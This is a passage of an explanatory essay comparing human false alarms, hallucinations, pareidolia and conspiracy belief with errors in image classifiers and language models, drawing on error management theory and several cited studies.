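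In 2009 the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko extended this reasoning to superstition, which they define as acting on a mistaken link between cause and effect. In their model, natural selection favours acting on a possible link if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the fitness gained from responding correctly, exceeds the fitness lost by responding. Mistakes are most common when the probability is low to moderate, because likely links are seldom wrong and very unlikely ones are rarely worth acting on.

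The model also shows how an animal could come to respond to something that never signals danger. Suppose that rustling grass means a predator 3% of the time and rustling leaves overhead never mean one. If an animal hears both equally often and can't tell them apart, a rustle means a predator 1.5% of the time. With Nesse's figures, the animal should flee from both sounds, whereas an animal that could tell them apart would flee only from the grass.

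Haselton and Buss tested their theory on dating. They predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because ancestral men lost more by missing a chance to reproduce than by being rejected. They also predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. In one study, 289 students rated what behaviours such as holding hands on a date would imply, on a scale from −3 to +3. Men put women's sexual interest at 1.02 on average, while women put their own at 0.13. Women put men's interest in commitment at 1.21, and men put their own at 1.65.

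These gaps are hard to interpret because nobody can measure intentions directly, and women may understate their own sexual interest. In another part of the study, the researchers therefore also compared men's ratings of women with women's ratings of other women. Men's ratings were still higher, but by much less (0.12 against −0.34, whereas women rated themselves −1.69). Men also saw less sexual interest in their sisters than in other women, as the theory predicts. But women also rated their brothers much lower than other men, which the theory had not predicted, so people may simply be reluctant to attribute sexual interest to a sibling.

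### Does a false alarm require a false belief?

Someone can flee from a noise that has a 2% chance of being a lion without believing that a lion is there. This is the main objection McKay and Efferson (2010) make to error management theory in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. Their example is a man who will approach a woman if he thinks he has at least a 1% chance of success. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time. His beliefs are accurate, even though he may look deluded. His behaviour is justified because he considers missing an interested woman much worse than being rejected.

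McKay and Efferson trace the confusion between belief and behavior partly to *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), which defines adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. One of its examples is that people expect an approaching object to arrive sooner than it does. This is safer than expecting it too late, but it would be better still to estimate the arrival time accurately and decide to move early. McKay and Efferson accept that false beliefs could be useful if something prevents accurate ones, such as the amount of brain tissue needed to calculate them, but they argue that Haselton and Nettle's theory needs this extra assumption.

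Their objection also applies to evidence that people see patterns in random events. In a 2009 study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, people playing a computer game predicted whether each search for fruit or another resource would succeed. The results were as random as coin tosses, but the players guessed as if successes came in streaks. This suggests that they falsely believed in streaks but doesn't prove it, because every way of guessing earned the same amount on average. A player who knew the results were random would have lost nothing by guessing in streaks.

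*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) replies that the extra assumption is usually true. People rarely know how likely their errors are or how much harm they would do, and working this out each time would be slow and error-prone. A built-in tendency to assume that a car is coming could be quicker and require less brainpower. It might also have been easier to evolve from existing abilities, since natural selection cannot pass through a worse design to reach a better one. These are good reasons to think that useful false beliefs could evolve, but they don't show that any particular human bias arose this way.

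Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used a game played for money to separate the effect of present costs from that of a possible inherited bias. A die roll set the hidden state to red with a one in three chance, and to blue otherwise. Each player received a private hint that was right 60% of the time, then guessed the colour. In one version, both errors cost 6 Swiss francs, counting the lost winnings. In the other, guessing blue when the state was red cost 12.

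Bayes' rule gives the best guess for a player who has only the hint:

| Hint | Probability of red | Best guess if errors cost the same | Best guess if missing red costs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 43% | Blue | Red |
| Blue | 25% | Blue | Blue |

Doubling the cost of missing red, when the two errors had cost the same, lowers the probability needed to guess red from 50% to 33%. When the state is blue, an ideal player with the same beliefs then guesses red 40% of the time instead of never. Raising the cost has the most effect when the two errors cost nearly the same. If missing red cost eleven times as much as wrongly guessing red instead of ten, the required probability would fall only from 9.1% to 8.3%.

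The real players also made the cheaper error more often when the two errors had different costs. In some sessions, the researchers tried to trigger a proposed bias toward suspecting that someone unseen is causing events (hyperactive agency detection). The screen described gains and losses in the red state as rewards and punishments from "we", instead of as a rise or fall in income. The wording had no detectable effect on the guesses. But changing the wording is a poor way to simulate a hidden enemy, so the result doesn't rule out such a bias.

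The paper's mathematical model suggests that an inherited bias would matter most when evidence is weak. Suppose there is no threat, people trust each signal to be right 60% of the time, and a bias makes an extra 20% of signals look threatening. Only 40% of signals then look harmless, and belief in the threat grows on average from any starting point. If people instead trust signals to be right 90% of the time, the same bias leaves 70% looking harmless, and belief in the threat grows on average only while it is below 25%.

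### When expectation outweighs the evidence

Many researchers think that the brain interprets what the senses detect by combining it with what it expects. For someone listening for a faint tone, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{tone} \mid \text{input})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{input})} = \frac{P(\text{tone})}{P(\text{silence})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{tone})}{P(\text{input} \mid \text{silence})}$$

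Suppose that what reaches the ear is four times as likely in silence as with a tone. A listener who expected a tone with 50% probability should lower that to 20%, but one who expected it with 90% probability should lower it only to 69%. If the input were 100 times as likely in silence, the second listener should lower it to 8%. A strong expectation can therefore outweigh weak evidence, but strong evidence can still correct it. On this account, people hallucinate when their brains give too much weight to expectations.

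Psychologists can test this by teaching people to expect a sound. According to *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Ellson pioneered the method in the 1940s. *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) used it to compare four groups. People in the first two groups had a psychotic illness, but only those in the first heard voices. The third group heard voices but had not sought treatment, and described themselves as psychics. The fourth neither heard voices nor had a psychotic illness.

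*Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the procedure:

1. The researchers measure how quiet a tone each person can hear.
2. In 12 blocks of 30 trials, the person sees a checkerboard, usually with a faint tone at first.
3. After each trial, the person presses a button to report whether there was a tone, and holds it down longer to show more confidence.
4. Over the session, more and more trials have no tone.

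People in all the groups sometimes confidently reported hearing tones that had not played. Those who heard voices in daily life made this mistake significantly more often. A mathematical model fitted to the responses suggested that voice-hearers gave more weight to their expectations and less to the sound itself. The model and brain scans also showed differences between people who had sought treatment and people who had not.

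A button press doesn't prove that someone heard a tone, because the person may just be more willing to answer "yes". The confidence reports make this less likely but can't rule it out. Other researchers have since found similar results in people at high risk of psychosis, according to *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*.

Researchers still dispute the explanation. If strong expectations cause hallucinations, people who hallucinate should be slow to change their expectations when the evidence contradicts them. But when *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* compared possible mechanisms, models that learned slowly did not meet its criteria. It also considers whether patients begin an experiment already expecting to hear something. That would fit tests in which they report too many sounds even though exactly half the trials contain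 one. But normal learning should weaken the expectation during the test, and the data don't fit that pattern.

The source of an expectation may also matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* cites studies in which people prone to hallucinations seemed to expect speech in any noisy sound, but were not unusually influenced by expectations the experimenter had taught them. Expecting speech can be useful. In one experiment, people who hear voices were better than others at detecting real speech in distorted recordings.

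### Faces in objects and plots in the news

Seeing a face in a cloud, a car or an electrical socket is called pareidolia. Both explanations could apply. Failing to notice a person or a predator could be fatal, and faces are so common that two dark spots above a line may be enough to suggest one. But unlike the hiker who jumps back from a stick, someone who sees a face in a socket usually knows that it isn't one, so pareidolia can be a false perception without a false belief.

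Belief in conspiracies involves explicit judgement, and some conspiracies are real, so a person can err by believing an unwarranted claim or doubting a warranted one. In *Believe or not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?*, Tagand, Muller and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to separate these errors. They asked 331 French speakers and 576 English speakers to judge warranted and unwarranted conspiracy claims, and measured each person's "conspiracy mentality", a general readiness to see conspiracies.

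People with a low conspiracy mentality believed fewer of the claims and underestimated how common conspiracies were. But they were better than people with a high conspiracy mentality at telling warranted claims from unwarranted ones. An invented example shows how both can be true when half the claims are warranted:

| Reader | Warranted claims believed | Unwarranted claims believed | All claims believed | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
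|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conspiracy mentality | 50% | 10% | 30% | 1.28 |
| High conspiracy mentality | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.84 |

The sceptical reader believes too few claims but is better at telling true ones from false ones. Making the other reader more cautious would reduce false alarms without closing this gap in sensitivity. The study doesn't establish what causes the gap. Sceptical people may reason better about evidence, or they may know more about which conspiracies turned out to be real.

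### Patterns that machines find

The best-known pictures of machine "hallucination" come from DeepDream, a program that Google engineers released in 2015. It starts with a photograph and a trained image classifier, and changes the photograph to strengthen whatever patterns the classifier already detects in it. If $a_i(x)$ is the response of feature $i$ to image $x$, the program repeatedly applies

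$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \sum_i a_i(x)\,\nabla a_i(x)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step and $\nabla a_i(x)$ is the change to the pixels that raises the feature's response fastest. Because this change is multiplied by $a_i(x)$, a feature with a strong response gets a bigger boost than one with a weak response, and a feature with no response gets none. In the simplest case, with independent linear features and a suitable step size, each step raises every response by 20%, and ten steps make it about six times as strong. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird gradually becomes a bird.

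DeepDream's best-known pictures are full of animals because the engineers used a network trained mostly on images of animals. The pictures show which patterns a network can respond to, but not how often it would mistake an ordinary cloud for a dog. A normal classifier processes a photograph once, without redrawing it to match its responses as DeepDream does.

Face detectors can be compared more directly with people. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), by Mark Hamilton and colleagues, presents 5,000 web images of objects in which people marked faces. A leading detector of human faces found far fewer of these faces than people did. When the researchers also trained it on animal faces, it found many more. They suggest that people see so many faces in objects partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people.

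The researchers also predicted that pareidolia would be most common in images of moderate complexity. A blank wall has nothing that could serve as eyes, while a very cluttered image has too many details that don't fit a face. Tests on people and on the detectors confirmed the prediction. So people and detectors can respond to image complexity in a similar way, even though the original detector was much less prone to pareidolia.

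Models that answer questions about pictures make a different error, reporting objects that are absent. In a 2023 test called POPE, models answered yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects were in a photograph. Half of the objects were not there, but some models answered "yes" almost every time. The models made more errors when the absent object was common, and especially when it often appears alongside something in the picture. A model might report a fork, for example, because the picture shows a plate and a knife.

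Learned expectations can also make these models miscount what is clearly visible. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving an animal an extra leg or adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Leading models of the time counted correctly in only about 17% of cases and usually gave the normal number instead. They were far more accurate on unaltered pictures. Newer models may do better.

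### Which causes do people and machines share?

People and machines both change their decisions when one kind of error is worse than another. Players in the colour game made more of the less serious errors when missing red became more serious, and GPT-5 changed its criterion when told in a prompt that one answer was risky. Language models also reported more flaws in safe code when warned about the harm of missing a security flaw. These experiments changed the consequences of errors at the moment of decision, whereas error management theory concerns a bias that evolved because of the consequences of past errors.

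Researchers can retrain a model with different rewards to see how its behavior changes, but they can't run a similar experiment on human evolution. Shi and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made their models refuse fewer unanswerable questions. This shows that past rewards can create a lasting tendency to answer. It doesn't show that natural selection gave people a similar tendency, because training adjusts one model's weights directly, while evolution works through differences in survival and reproduction over many generations.

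Strong expectations also cause errors in both people and machines, although the mechanisms may differ. The checkerboard led people to report a tone in silence, and familiar objects lead models to report other objects that usually appear with them. But the account of human hallucination applies when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, while the models in the 2025 test also miscounted legs and stripes that were clearly visible. A language model that invents a birthday may have no evidence about the date.

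People and machines may both give an answer because the situation calls for one. In 1980 the psychologists Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked young children meaningless questions, such as whether milk is bigger than water, and nearly all the children answered. A classifier without a reject option must also answer, and training can make a language model guess. The children were probably trying to cooperate with an adult, so the pressure on them had a different source. Pressure to answer can explain a false answer, but not why someone would hear a tone or see a face that isn't there.

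Seeing too many examples of a target can cause false alarms in both people and machines. If weapons were much more common in a detector's training images than they are in use, it will raise too many alarms unless it is corrected for the difference. Similarly, the early trials of the tone experiment teach people to expect a sound that later becomes rarer. People can adjust during the session, but an ordinary classifier keeps the same weights until someone retrains it. Too many examples might also explain false reports of security flaws, but that explanation is still untested.

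Hallucination means something different in people and machines. A person who hallucinates has an experience, such as hearing a voice, while a text-only language model has no senses that could malfunction. Even a program that marks a face on a socket has only given part of an image a high score, which is not evidence that it experiences a face. A person can see the face and still correctly say that the object is a socket, but a face detector produces only the label and has no separate judgement with which to reject it.
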